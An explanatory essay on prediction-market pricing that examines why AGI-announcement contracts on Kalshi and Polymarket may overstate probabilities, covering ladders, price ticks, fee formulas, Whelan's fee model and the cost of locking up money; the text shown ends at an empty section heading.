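# Why unlikely outcomes are overpriced in prediction markets, and what this does to AGI date forecasts

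## What are AGI date contracts, and how is a probability read from their prices?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as the result of an election. The two largest are Kalshi and Polymarket. Both have listed contracts on whether a company will announce by a given date that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Journalists and forecasters quote the prices as probabilities, so if a contract on an announcement before 2027 costs 15 cents, they report a 15% chance. This rule of thumb is reasonable for contracts that cost around 50 cents and pay out soon. It works less well for very cheap contracts and for contracts that take years to pay, and AGI date contracts can be either.

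### From a price to a probability

A binary contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The opposite contract, called No, pays one dollar if the event does not happen. Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability *p*, and Yes costs *c* dollars. Buying Yes earns an expected profit of *p* − *c*. Buying No costs 1 − *c*, so its expected profit is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *p*. A trader who cares only about average profit therefore buys Yes when the price is below *p*, buys No when it is above *p*, and has no reason to trade when they are equal. If many traders act like this, and it costs them nothing to trade or to wait, the price should settle near their shared estimate. These conditions hold only roughly on a real exchange, but Polymarket omits them when it writes in its documentation that the price "directly represents the market's belief in the probability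 of that outcome."

Yes and No prices sum to about a dollar because exactly one of the two contracts will pay out a dollar. Polymarket creates the contracts in pairs, for a dollar a pair. When one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes the dollar and issues one share of each. If a pair cost less than a dollar, anyone could buy both contracts and keep the difference.

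The prices of Yes and No sum to only about a dollar because each contract has more than one price at a time. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers that traders have posted and nobody has yet accepted. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the bid, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the ask. In an example from Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook*, the best bid for Yes is 71 cents and the best ask is 74. The same offers set a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29 for No, since buying Yes at 71 cents amounts to selling No at 29. Somebody who bought both Yes and No would pay 74 + 29 = 103 cents for a certain dollar, and somebody who sold both would collect 71 + 26 = 97. The three-cent difference from a dollar in each case is the spread, the gap between bid and ask. The midpoints between bid and ask are 72.5 cents for Yes and 27.5 for No, which sum to exactly a dollar.

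The trader who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. A taker on Kalshi can use a quick order, which executes at once at the best prices in the book, according to Kalshi's *Order types*. A maker names a price in a limit order, which may stay in the book for months. Every trade on Kalshi has a maker and a taker, as Burgi, Deng and Whelan explain in a study of the exchange. The last traded price therefore depends on whether the latest taker was buying or selling, as well as on traders' opinions. In the example above, it would be 71 cents if the latest taker was selling and 74 if the latest taker was buying, even if nobody had changed their mind in between.

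Polymarket's website displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask, or the last trade price if the spread is wider than 10 cents. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, it would show 37%, but a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34.

For cheap contracts, the spread between the buying and selling prices can be large relative to the price. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* lists contracts on the market value of the AI company Anthropic when it goes public. At one point, Yes on a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3. The No price implies a Yes bid of 62.7 cents, so the midpoint is 65.5%, which the page displayed. For a value below $1.25 trillion, Yes cost 2.4 cents and No cost 99.4, which implies a bid of 0.6 cents and gives the displayed midpoint of 1.5%. The second contract had a much smaller spread, 1.8 cents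 against 5.6, but its buying price was four times its selling price. Traders call a contract this cheap a longshot, usually meaning one below about 10 cents, and call one priced at 90 cents or more a favorite.

### Reading a ladder

A single contract gives one probability. To get a distribution over dates, an exchange lists a ladder of contracts, called rungs, on the same event with successive deadlines. The price of a rung is read as the probability that the event happens before its deadline, and the difference between the prices of two rungs as the probability that it happens between their deadlines. The price of the first rung gives the early tail. One minus the price of the last rung gives the late tail, which covers every later date and the possibility that the event never happens.

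Kalshi's ladder on OpenAI has three contracts, for an AGI announcement before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. In April 2026, the crypto wallet Solflare, which resells these contracts, listed them at 15, 26 and 44 cents on its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. These prices imply a 15% probability of an announcement by the end of 2026, 11% in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, and 56% later or never.

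The subtraction corresponds to a trade that anyone can make. Ignoring the spread, a trader who wants to bet that the announcement will come in 2027 can buy Yes on "before 2028" for 26 cents and No on "before 2027" for 85 cents, $1.11 in all. If the announcement comes before 2027, only the Yes contract pays. If it comes after 2027 or never, only the No contract pays. If it comes during 2027, both pay. The trader is sure to get one dollar back and pays the other 11 cents for a second dollar that arrives only if the announcement comes in 2027, so 11 cents is the price of the interval. The trade is awkward because it ties up $1.11 on the exchange to make an 11-cent bet.

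Pricing errors affect some parts of the distribution more than others. If every contract were priced two cents too high, the probabilities for the intervals between dates would still be correct, but the probability of AGI arriving by the first date would be two points too high, and the probability of it not arriving by the last date would be two points too low. If only the first contract were overpriced, the probability for the next interval would be too low by the same amount, and the probability of AGI not arriving by the last date would not change. Small errors on individual contracts can therefore be concentrated at the ends of the distribution, which are usually what people want to know about when they ask whether AGI might come very soon or not for decades.

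### The contracts on offer

Each contract in the OpenAI ladder pays if OpenAI announces before that contract's deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome. The terms on Solflare's page don't define AGI.

Kalshi's other ladder covers any company, public or private. In June 2026 it had 13 rungs, the last for an announcement before January 1, 2031. Its rules, which appear in full in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, are stricter about wording. The company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like," "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not count. At least two business news outlets on Kalshi's list must also have covered the company, which excludes a firm set up just to announce AGI. People who hold material non-public information may not trade, which bars those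 who know most about what a company will announce.

Polymarket has offered contracts with a single deadline instead of a ladder. According to the data site Struct, its 2025 contract paid if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced by December 31 that it had created an AGI. The main source for settling the contract was official information from OpenAI, and the second was a consensus of credible reporting. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026. Kalshi's price in April 2026 was 15 cents, no lower than before, although a quarter of the year had passed.

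The dated quotes for the two Kalshi ladders are from spring 2026. Those for the any-company ladder come from *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page on the tracking site PredictMarketCap.

| Announcement before | OpenAI ladder, April 2026, from Solflare | Any-company ladder, March 28, 2026, from PredictMarketCap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 15% | |
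| January 2028 | 26% | |
| April 2028 | | 51% |
| July 2028 | | 48% |
| January 2029 | | 56% |
| January 2030 | 44% | 57% |
| January 2031 | | 62% |

The any-company prices are higher where the two ladders overlap, as they should be, since an announcement by OpenAI would normally count for both. But in the right-hand column, April 2028 is priced above July 2028, which can't be right because any announcement before April is also before July. Subtracting the April price from the July price would give the second quarter of 2028 a probability of minus three percent.

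A trader could in principle profit from this by buying Yes on July at 48 cents and No on April at 49 cents. Together they cost 97 cents, and at least one of them must pay a dollar. But the displayed prices may be midpoints or old trades, at which nobody could have bought. Even at those prices, the dollar might not arrive until April 2028. The three-cent profit would then be a return of about 1.5% a year before fees, so traders had little reason to hurry to correct the mistake.

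The longer intervals have a similar problem. On March 28 the ladder implied a 1% chance of an announcement in 2029 and a 5% chance of one in 2030. An undated listing of the same ladder on Solflare has the last three rungs at 64, 71 and 73 cents, which implies 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030. It is hard to think of news that would make 2029 seven times as likely and 2030 less than half as likely. More probably, each rung is off by a few cents, and those errors make up most of the small difference between one rung and the next. The ladder's broad shape seems worth taking seriously, but the figure for any single year is much less reliable.

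Thin trading is part of the reason. According to Struct, Polymarket's 2025 contract drew $358,000 in volume over its life. Volume counts every trade, so the amount at stake at any one time (the open interest) was probably smaller. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. One of the 2025 contract's last trades was for about 1,750 Yes shares at a tenth of a cent each, or $1.75 in total. The matching No shares, at 99.9 cents each, came to about $1,750, so at that price betting against the outcome took about a thousand times as much money as betting on it.

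### An announcement is not AGI

All of these contracts pay when a company announces AGI, whether or not AGI exists. So even a perfectly unbiased price would be the probability of an announcement, which differs from the probability of AGI in a way that can be written down. For any deadline:

P(announcement) − P(AGI) = P(announcement without AGI) − P(AGI without announcement)

The first term on the right covers hype, loose definitions and honest mistakes, and it pushes the price above the probability of AGI. The second term lowers the price, because it covers cases in which a company builds AGI but keeps quiet or calls it something else. For the OpenAI ladder, it also includes every case in which a competitor builds AGI while OpenAI has announced nothing.

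Public remarks in 2026 by Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, are a real example of the first term. In March, Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. Keegan's *Jensen Huang* recounts that he then hedged, saying the question had been about a company worth a billion dollars. Kalshi's any-company ladder was still trading on March 28, so the remark had not settled it.

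Huang returned to the subject on Nvidia's earnings call in August. AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again* reports that he announced the company had achieved AGI and then called the milestone "senseless." *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a fuller version of his wording, which is weaker. In that version, Huang said that for many tasks it was possible to say that "we" had achieved AGI. A chief executive's statement on an earnings call is surely official, but a contract's entire value can depend on questions such as whether "for many tasks" amounts to an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI.

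Then in September Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived in the form of OpenAI's new model Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). On a plain reading, his post fits neither Kalshi ladder, because Nvidia was not describing its own achievement and OpenAI did not make the announcement.

No agreed test could settle such cases, as Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) pointed out after the podcast. A company can therefore largely choose when to use the word, and may have commercial reasons for choosing a date. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the end of 2026 as the date for AGI, and argues that he needs to claim AGI before OpenAI goes public in 2027. That motive is the outlet's guess, but if it is even partly right, the contracts with the earliest dates reflect OpenAI's publicity plans more than its technology.

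The probability can differ by many points depending on the question. In the table, the probability of an AGI announcement before 2030 is 57% if any company counts and 44% if only OpenAI does. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, The Information found traders evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. That question doesn't require an announcement, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Kalshi's.

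Four things can also make the prices inaccurate as forecasts of announcements. Exchanges let prices move only in fixed steps, called ticks, so the lowest possible price may be higher than a very unlikely outcome's probability. Fees reduce the small profit from betting against a longshot, so some pricing errors aren't worth correcting. Money in a contract that pays in 2030 can't earn a return elsewhere until then, and traders want compensation for that. Finally, buyers may pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern known from racetracks as the favorite-longshot bias.

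## How low can a price go, given price steps and fees?

Until Kalshi introduced finer price steps, nobody could buy a contract there for less than one cent. The lowest price above zero, or price floor, is usually one price step. A one-cent floor can make a nearly impossible event look more likely than it is, but by at most one percentage point. Fees make longshots a worse purchase, sometimes a much worse one, but they barely change the price that people read as a probability.

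### From one cent to a hundredth of a cent

Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024), filed with its regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, covers a contract on whether the president would formally nominate a given person to the cabinet. It sets a minimum price step of $0.01, allows prices only from $0.01 to $0.99, and limits each member to 25,000 contracts. A member who thought the nomination impossible and sold that many Yes contracts at $0.01 would therefore have to put up $24,750 to earn at most $250.

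In an early, undated note to programmers, Kalshi announced that it would introduce prices below a cent so that events with a probability close to 0% or 100% could be priced more accurately. At the time, every market still used one-cent steps. By April 2026, Kalshi had three price grids, according to its *Fixed-Point Migration* (2026). One used one-cent steps throughout, another used tenth-of-a-cent steps throughout, and the third used tenth-of-a-cent steps below 10 cents and above 90 cents, with one-cent steps in between.

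In November, Kalshi (2026) documented a larger set of price grids, with steps from one cent down to a hundredth of a cent. The smallest steps apply to combos, which are bets on several events at once, and only at prices below 1 cent or above 99 cents. Kalshi assigns a grid to each market separately and can change it while the market is open.

Polymarket also sets the tick separately for each contract. *Get tick size*, its reference page for programmers, uses one cent as its example. The tick can shrink when the "price approaches limits," according to Polymarket's data feed documentation, which gives the example of a change from one cent to a tenth of a cent. The only figures for those limits, below 4 cents and above 96, come from a weak source, PolyArb's *Tick size*, which is a glossary entry by a seller of trading bots. Polymarket also makes exceptions. In July 2026 it gave World Cup markets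 a tick of a quarter of a cent, according to its *Predictions Changelog* (2026).

Kalshi states each market's price grid in its data feed, not in its general documentation, so the documentation doesn't show which grid the AGI ladders use. The April quotes for the OpenAI ladder were all in whole cents, but every Kalshi grid allows whole-cent prices, so the quotes don't identify the grid either. By the end, people were trading Polymarket's 2025 contract on an OpenAI announcement at a tenth of a cent, so its tick must have been that size or smaller. For Kalshi, the safest assumption is a one-cent floor, which gives the largest possible error.

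### An event with a probability of 0.2%

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2%, everybody knows it, and the price step is one cent. Ignoring fees and waiting time for now, a Yes contract is worth 0.2 cents on average, so nobody who cares about profit will pay a cent for it. Sellers will offer it at 1 cent because they expect to keep 0.8 cents of that. They would also accept half a cent, but the exchange would reject the order. The order book therefore has an ask of 1 cent and no bid.

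A website can turn this into a probability in several ways. If it uses the midpoint and counts the missing bid as zero, it gets 0.5 cents, which overstates the probability by 0.3 percentage points. If it uses the last trade, and somebody bought a contract for fun at 1 cent, it overstates the probability by 0.8 points. These estimates are 2.5 and five times the true 0.2%, but both are off by less than a percentage point.

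If prices move in steps of a tenth of a cent, one trader could bid 0.1 cents and another could ask 0.3 cents. The midpoint, 0.2 cents, would then be exactly right, and the last trade would be off by a tenth of a percentage point.

Rounding can also make the figure too low. An event with a probability of 0.7% has the same order book on a one-cent grid, with no bid and an ask of 1 cent, so its midpoint of 0.5% is too low. If the bid and ask are the nearest permitted prices below and above the true probability, the midpoint is off by at most half a tick and the last trade by at most a whole tick. The midpoint is certain to be too high only when the probability is below half a tick.

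If 20 candidates with no real chance in the same market each last traded at 1 cent, those prices add up to 20%. Prices in a ladder do not add up this way, because the price of each rung already includes all the earlier dates. However many rungs are at the minimum price, the probability of an announcement by the last of those dates is overstated by at most one tick.

Near the price floor, the rungs become impossible to tell apart. If the true probabilities for three successive deadlines were 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9%, all three contracts would have an ask of 1 cent and no bid. Subtracting one price from the next would give a probability of zero for each interval between deadlines. Rounding also affects intervals far from the floor. With one-cent steps, the last trade on each rung can be off by up to a cent, so the difference between two rungs can be off by up to two cents. The any-company ladder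 gives a 2% probability of an announcement in 2030, which is no larger than this possible rounding error.

The minimum price didn't affect the earliest contract in the OpenAI series when it cost 15 cents. It would start to matter in the last weeks of 2026 if OpenAI still hadn't announced AGI and the price had fallen to a cent or two.

### Prices below one cent in practice

Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation shows how low prices can now go. In early November 2026, Yes on a valuation of $2.5 trillion or more cost 0.3 cents and No cost 99.8 cents. The No price implies a Yes bid of 0.2 cents, so the midpoint was 0.25%. For a valuation between $2.25 and $2.5 trillion, Yes cost 0.6 cents and No cost 99.7 cents, for a midpoint of 0.45%. Trading volume was only about $12,000 for the first contract and $17,000 for the second.

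With a one-cent tick, both contracts would probably have had no bid, an ask of 1 cent and a midpoint of 0.5%. The finer tick therefore changed the first probability by 0.25 percentage points and the second by 0.05. It made a larger difference to anyone using the asking price. The favorite, at 68.3 cents, was also priced in tenths of a cent, so this market apparently had small steps at all prices.

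The same market contains much larger errors that the tick doesn't cause. Yes on a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion cost 11.1 cents, but No cost 96.8 cents, which implies a bid for Yes of only 3.2 cents. Treating the asking price as the probability gives 11%, while the midpoint gives about 7%. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14, although exactly one of them pays a dollar. The eight midpoints add up to 100.9%, close to the correct total of 100%.

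Polymarket's own page gave three different probabilities for the leading valuation range. It showed the midpoint of 65.5%, but its answers to frequently asked questions gave 68%, which is the asking price, and its summary of recent news gave 62.8%, which is close to the bid. A spread this wide could easily put a quoted probability off by three or four points. Using the midpoint removes most of that error, though in a thin market the true consensus may not lie halfway between a bid and an ask that are far apart.

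### Why a tick cannot explain a price of 4 cents

Suppose instead that the event with a probability of 0.2% trades at 4 cents, and that the spread is narrow. Someone who sells Yes at that price keeps 4 cents in 998 cases out of 1,000 and loses 96 cents in the other two, for an average gain of 3.8 cents. Another trader could undercut that seller by offering 3 cents, and a third could offer 2. One-cent price steps allow both offers and would stop the undercutting only at 1 cent, so rounding can explain one cent of the price but not the other three.

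A price that stays at 4 cents must therefore have another cause. Either too few people are willing to sell, or enough people want to buy at 4 cents to take everything on offer. Sellers have so little to gain that fees might put them off.

### What the exchanges charge

For most markets, Kalshi set the trading fee with this formula, in dollars:

fee = 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent

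*C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. Kalshi describes the fee as a percentage of expected earnings because a buyer gains 1 − *P* if the contract pays out, which has an implied probability of *P*. Before rounding, the fee per contract is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, and 0.07 cents at 1 cent or 99 cents.

The schedule containing the formula is several years old, but the rate still applies. InGame (2026), a trade publication that checked the main US platforms' fees in September, reports that Kalshi has not changed the formula since launch. In an example in Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the fee on a purchase at 5.5 cents is $0.00363825, which equals 0.07 × 0.055 × 0.945.

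Kalshi originally charged fees only to takers. According to Kalshi's *Fees*, some markets now also charge makers. The maker rate in those markets is 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate, as 0xinsider explains.

Polymarket uses the same formula with lower rates and charges only takers. Its rate is now 0.05 for technology, finance and elections, 0.01 for economics and culture, and zero for geopolitics. An earlier version of the fee schedule, Polymarket's *Fees*, listed a technology rate of 0.04, which rose on November 20, 2026. Polymarket filed the Anthropic market under technology, so a new AGI contract would probably pay 0.05 too. According to InGame, Polymarket charged no fees through most of 2025, so trading in its 2025 AGI contract was free for most of the contract's life.

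Some brokers charge a flat fee instead. Robinhood, which gives its customers access to Kalshi's exchange, charges 2 cents per contract whatever the contract's price, one cent for Kalshi and one for itself.

At a price of 1 cent, the buyer stakes 1 cent per contract and the seller can gain at most 1 cent. Each percentage in the table is therefore the fee as a share of either amount.

| Fee at a price of 1 cent | 1 contract | 100 contracts |
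|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, taker | 1 cent (100%) | 7 cents (7%) |
| Kalshi, maker, where charged | 1 cent (100%) | 2 cents (2%) |
| Polymarket, taker, technology | 0.05 cents (5%) | 5 cents (5%) |
| Robinhood | 2 cents (200%) | $2 (200%) |

The 100% in the first row comes from rounding. The formula gives a fee of 0.0693 cents for one contract at 1 cent, which Kalshi rounds up to 1 cent because it keeps ordinary members' balances in whole cents. The buyer therefore pays 2 cents for a contract priced at 1 cent. A taker on the other side pays 99 cents plus a 1-cent fee for a contract that pays at most a dollar.

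When rounding makes the fees on a single order too high, Kalshi refunds the excess. Suppose an order for 100 contracts at 1 cent each fills in 100 separate pieces. Kalshi charges a cent on each piece, or a dollar in total, but refunds 93 cents as the order fills, leaving the proper fee of 7 cents. Someone who placed 100 separate one-contract orders would pay the full dollar in fees.

Smaller price steps do not help people who trade in very small amounts. Where Kalshi allows a price of a tenth of a cent, an ordinary member who buys one contract still pays a whole cent. Direct members, whose balances are recorded to the hundredth of a cent, largely avoid this problem, as do people who buy hundreds of contracts at once.

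### How far fees can move a price

A fee creates a no-trade range, the prices at which someone with a given belief wouldn't gain by buying either Yes or No. If the price is *c* and the fee per contract is *F*, a taker who believes the probability is *p* will buy Yes only if *p* is above *c* + *F*, and No only if *p* is below *c* − *F*. With Kalshi's taker fee and an order large enough for rounding not to matter, someone who believes the probability is 4% will buy Yes if it costs less than about 3.75 cents, and No if Yes costs more than about 4.29 cents. For a belief of 0.2%, the range is about 0.19 to 0.21 cents. The fee could therefore keep the price about 0.3 cents too high in the first case and about 0.01 cents too high in the second.

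This is far too little to explain a price of 4 cents for an event with a probability of 0.2%. A trader who bets against the event by buying 1,000 No contracts at 96 cents pays $960 plus a fee of $2.69. The trader gains $40 before the fee if the event does not happen. The 0.2% chance that it does happen lowers the average gain by $2, so the expected profit after the fee is $35.31, or 3.7% of the money put up. A trader who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it does better, because the maker fee is lower or zero. A return of 3.7% is attractive if the contract pays out next month but poor if the money is tied up for several years, so the waiting time matters more than the fee.

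Flat fees can distort prices more. A Robinhood customer who buys No at 99 cents pays $1.01, including a 2-cent fee, for a contract worth at most a dollar. At 98 cents, the customer can at best break even. Someone who can trade only this way has no reason to bet against any event priced at 2 cents or less, even an impossible one. If every trader paid this fee, longshot prices could stay at 2 cents. But anyone who trades directly on Kalshi and in bulk pays only a small share of the gain in fees, and a few such traders with enough money could bring the price down for everyone.

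A 2% commission on winning bets can leave a seller of longshots with a profit or a loss, depending on what the percentage applies to. InGame reports that ProphetX takes 2% of net winnings, while FanDuel Predicts takes 2% of the payout. Someone who pays 99 cents to bet against an event and wins receives a dollar, for net winnings of 1 cent. ProphetX would take 0.02 cents of that, while FanDuel Predicts would take 2 cents, turning the win into a 1-cent loss.

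Deposit fees probably have little effect on prices. Kalshi charges 2% on debit card deposits, about twice what a trader can earn by betting against an event priced at 1 cent. But bank transfers are free, and a trader can spread the cost of one deposit over many bets.

### Whelan's model: worse returns without higher prices

These calculations show when a fee would stop a single trader. The price at which a whole market settles depends on how many people remain on each side and how much they want to buy. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, calculated that price with a model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. Traders disagree about the probability, but their beliefs are spread symmetrically around the true one. They maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them averse to risk. The price settles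 where people want to buy as many Yes contracts as No contracts.

Without fees, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *b* buys this many Yes contracts at price *c*:

*w* × (*b* − *c*) / (*c* × (1 − *c*))

The top of the fraction is the trader's expected profit per contract, and the bottom measures the contract's risk. If the result is negative, the trader buys No. Since beliefs are symmetric, the two sides balance when *c* equals the true probability.

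A flat fee *F* raises what the buyer of Yes pays to *c* + *F* and what the buyer of No pays to 1 − *c* + *F*. The demand for each becomes:

Yes: *w* × (*b* − *c* − *F*) / ((*c* + *F*) × (1 − *c* − *F*))

No: *w* × (*c* − *b* − *F*) / ((*c* − *F*) × (1 − *c* + *F*))

For a longshot, the denominator of the Yes formula is larger than that of the No formula. At a price of 10 cents and a fee of 1 cent, they are 0.0979 and 0.0819. If one trader's belief is as far above the price as another's is below it, the one buying Yes will therefore want 16% fewer contracts than the one buying No. Since every Yes contract needs a matching No, the price has to fall to attract more Yes buyers, so in this model a fee makes longshots underpriced.

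In Whelan's numerical solution of the model, a flat fee of 1 cent lowers the prices of the least likely outcomes to about 15% below their true probability. With Kalshi's formula, they fall only about 3% below, because the fee shrinks along with the price. These are percentages of the price, so for an event with a probability of 1%, Kalshi's fee lowers the price by about 0.03 cents.

Buyers of longshots still do badly. In that example, a buyer pays 0.97 cents plus a fee of about 0.07, or roughly 1.04 cents for something worth 1 cent on average. The loss is between 3% and 4% of the stake, in line with the 3.5% that Whelan calculates for the least likely outcomes. A buyer of No pays 99.03 cents plus the same fee, or about 99.10 cents for something worth 99 cents on average, and loses only 0.1%. The fee is a much larger share of the longshot buyer's stake.

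Longshot buyers can therefore lose money after fees even if longshots aren't overpriced. Suppose an event with a probability of 1% is priced at exactly 1 cent. Someone who buys 100 contracts on Kalshi pays $1.07 including fees and gets back a dollar on average, a loss of 6.5%. Someone who buys a single contract pays 2 cents and loses half the stake on average. A test of price accuracy based on buyers' returns has to exclude fees.

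Whether longshots are slightly too cheap or slightly too expensive depends on how the exchange charges fees. In the model, they are also slightly too cheap when the exchange takes a flat percentage of winnings, as the British exchanges Betfair and Smarkets do. Whelan then applied Kalshi's formula to winning bets only, so that longshot buyers would pay a smaller share of their profits. More of them bought, which raised the price about as far above the true probability as Kalshi's actual fee pushes it below. The buyers still lost more per dollar than people who backed favorites, because the higher price offset their savings on fees.

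The model's weakest assumption is that mistaken beliefs cancel out. A fee drives away the people whose beliefs are closest to the price, who in the model are also the most accurate, so the price depends on people who are further off in both directions. Whelan points out that how well this works depends on the event. For AGI announcements, there is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel, since enthusiasts may be more willing to bet than skeptics. But at a price of 1 cent, Kalshi's fee excludes only people whose beliefs are within 0.07 percentage points of the price, so it can do little to make the errors lopsided. A flat fee of 2 cents would leave only people who think the probability is at least 3%, three times what the price implies.

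## Why do contracts that resolve years from now stay above their probability?

For months in 2025, Polymarket traders paid about 4 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if Jesus Christ returned before the end of the year. Bettors put $3.3 million into it, according to Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket*. Price steps and fees can explain at most about a cent of the price, so the rest has another cause.

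The most likely cause is that traders want a return for tying up their money until the contract resolves. With Yes at 4 cents, No cost 96 cents. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) calculates that someone who spent $1,000 on No at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on the exchange for most of the year. Buying No on an impossible event is like lending 96 cents and getting back a dollar at the end of the year. If nobody will make that loan for less than 4% interest, No can't cost more than about 96 cents. Since the prices of Yes and No add up to a dollar, Yes can't cost less than about 4 cents, even if every trader thinks the event is impossible.

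### The no-trade range

The lock-up cost is the return a trader gives up by leaving money in a contract. The discount factor *D* is the value today of a dollar paid when the contract resolves. If the trader could earn interest at a rate *r* elsewhere and the contract pays out in *t* years, then *D* = *e*^(−*rt*). At 4% a year, a dollar paid in three years is worth 88.7 cents now.

Take a trader who cares only about average profit, thinks the event has probability *p*, and can buy Yes at a price *c*. Yes is worth *pD* to this trader. No is worth (1 − *p*)*D* and costs 1 − *c*. The trader will therefore:

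buy Yes if *c* < *pD*

buy No if *c* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*

At any price between the two limits, the trader does better by keeping the money elsewhere. If waiting costs nothing, *D* is 1 and both limits equal *p*.

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening, the contract pays $1 in three years, and the trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Yes is worth 0.9 cents to the trader today, and No is worth 87.8 cents. Since No costs $1 minus the price of Yes, the trader buys No only if Yes costs more than 12.2 cents. If Yes costs 10 cents, the trader has no reason to bet against it, even though they think the price is ten times too high.

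The range is always 1 − *D* wide, or 11.3 cents in this example, but it is lopsided for unlikely events. With a belief of 1%, it extends 0.1 cents below the belief and 11.2 cents above it. With a belief of 50%, it runs evenly from 44.3 to 55.7 cents. The midpoint of the range is:

[*pD* + 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*] / 2 = 1/2 + *D*(*p* − 1/2)

Waiting pulls this midpoint toward 50 cents, because *D* shrinks its distance from 50. For the belief of 1%, the midpoint is 6.5 cents.

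The midpoint is a useful reference, but the price can differ from it. If everybody agreed on 1%, nobody would trade between 0.9 and 12.2 cents, so an old quote could stay anywhere in that range. People who want Yes for other reasons have to pay what sellers demand, which is the top of the range. For an impossible event a year away, with interest at 4%, the top is 3.9 cents, about what people paid for the contract on Jesus.

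An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on positions. If it pays a rate *i* on a position's current market value, waiting costs the trader only *r* − *i*, so *D* becomes *e*^(−(*r* − *i*)*t*). Kalshi now pays 3.5%. The table shows the range in cents for a trader who believes the probability is 1% and could earn 4% elsewhere.

| Time to payout | Range, no interest | Midpoint | Range, 3.5% interest | Midpoint |
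|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1.0 to 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 0.9 to 12.2 | 6.5 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 0.8 to 18.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 2.2 |

Interest of 4% would close the range for this trader. It helps less if the trader expects higher returns from other investments. Someone who wants the 10% a year that stocks have historically returned would buy No on the three-year contract only if Yes cost more than 26.7 cents without interest, or 18.5 cents with it. Requiring 10% is probably too demanding, since a bet against a 1% event is much safer than stocks.

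The range also answers a common challenge to skeptics. When a contract on a bird flu pandemic cost 16 cents, Tim Babb argued that anyone allowed to use Polymarket must either bet against it or concede a chance of at least 16%. The LessWrong post *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately conclude* replies that a skeptic may simply not want to lend Polymarket the 84 cents that a No share costs. According to a comment on the post, a price and an interest rate together give a range of beliefs at which nobody bets. If payout were a year away and interest were 4%, that range would run from about 13% to 17%. Someone who thought the chance was 5% would have less reason not to bet, because No would return 13% on average.

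### Who buys Yes on an impossible event?

Lock-up costs keep traders from selling Yes for less than 4 cents, but they don't explain why anybody buys it, since a contract on an impossible event is worth nothing at any interest rate.

Neyman (2025) suggested in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* that the buyers hoped to resell. A comment on Neyman's post gives an example. One trader buys Yes for 3 cents and another buys No for 97. In November, the No holder sees a candidate for mayor of New York trading at 70 cents and thinks the true chance is 85%. To free up cash for that bet, the No holder sells for 95 cents. Yes is now worth 5 cents, so its holder can sell for a gain of 2 cents, even though nobody thinks Jesus's return has become more likely.

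On this account, prices for very unlikely events should rise when traders have many good uses for their cash. Neyman's evidence is from the 2024 US election. In June, Polymarket traders still priced a Democratic win in Kentucky at 6.5%, while Neyman put the real chance at about 1%. Traders who didn't bet against it were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year, so a discount rate based on Treasury bills would have been much too low that summer.

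In the spring of 2025, the rates were closer. Another commenter calculated that No on the Jesus contract, at 97.3 cents with nine months left, returned 3.6% a year, slightly less than the 4.0% on a one-year Treasury bill. The same commenter questioned the resale theory. Yes should lose value as the end of the year approaches and the loan gets shorter, so its buyers lose money unless the demand for cash jumps.

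Polymarket's incentives may also have contributed. It rewards traders for posting offers, and when a price is below 10 cents, they have to offer both to buy and to sell to qualify. A trader could therefore bid for Yes just to collect the reward. Gizmodo also reports that people were betting on whether the price of the 2026 version of the contract would pass 5%, which gave those betting that it would a reason to buy Yes and push the price up.

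Gizmodo also reports that the 2025 contract traded at around 3% by the end of the year. If that is right, ordinary interest can't explain that price, because a No contract bought for 97 cents with a month left returns 44% at an annual rate. Some buyers of Yes must have had other motives, and too few traders cared enough to bet against them.

### From one trader's range to a market price

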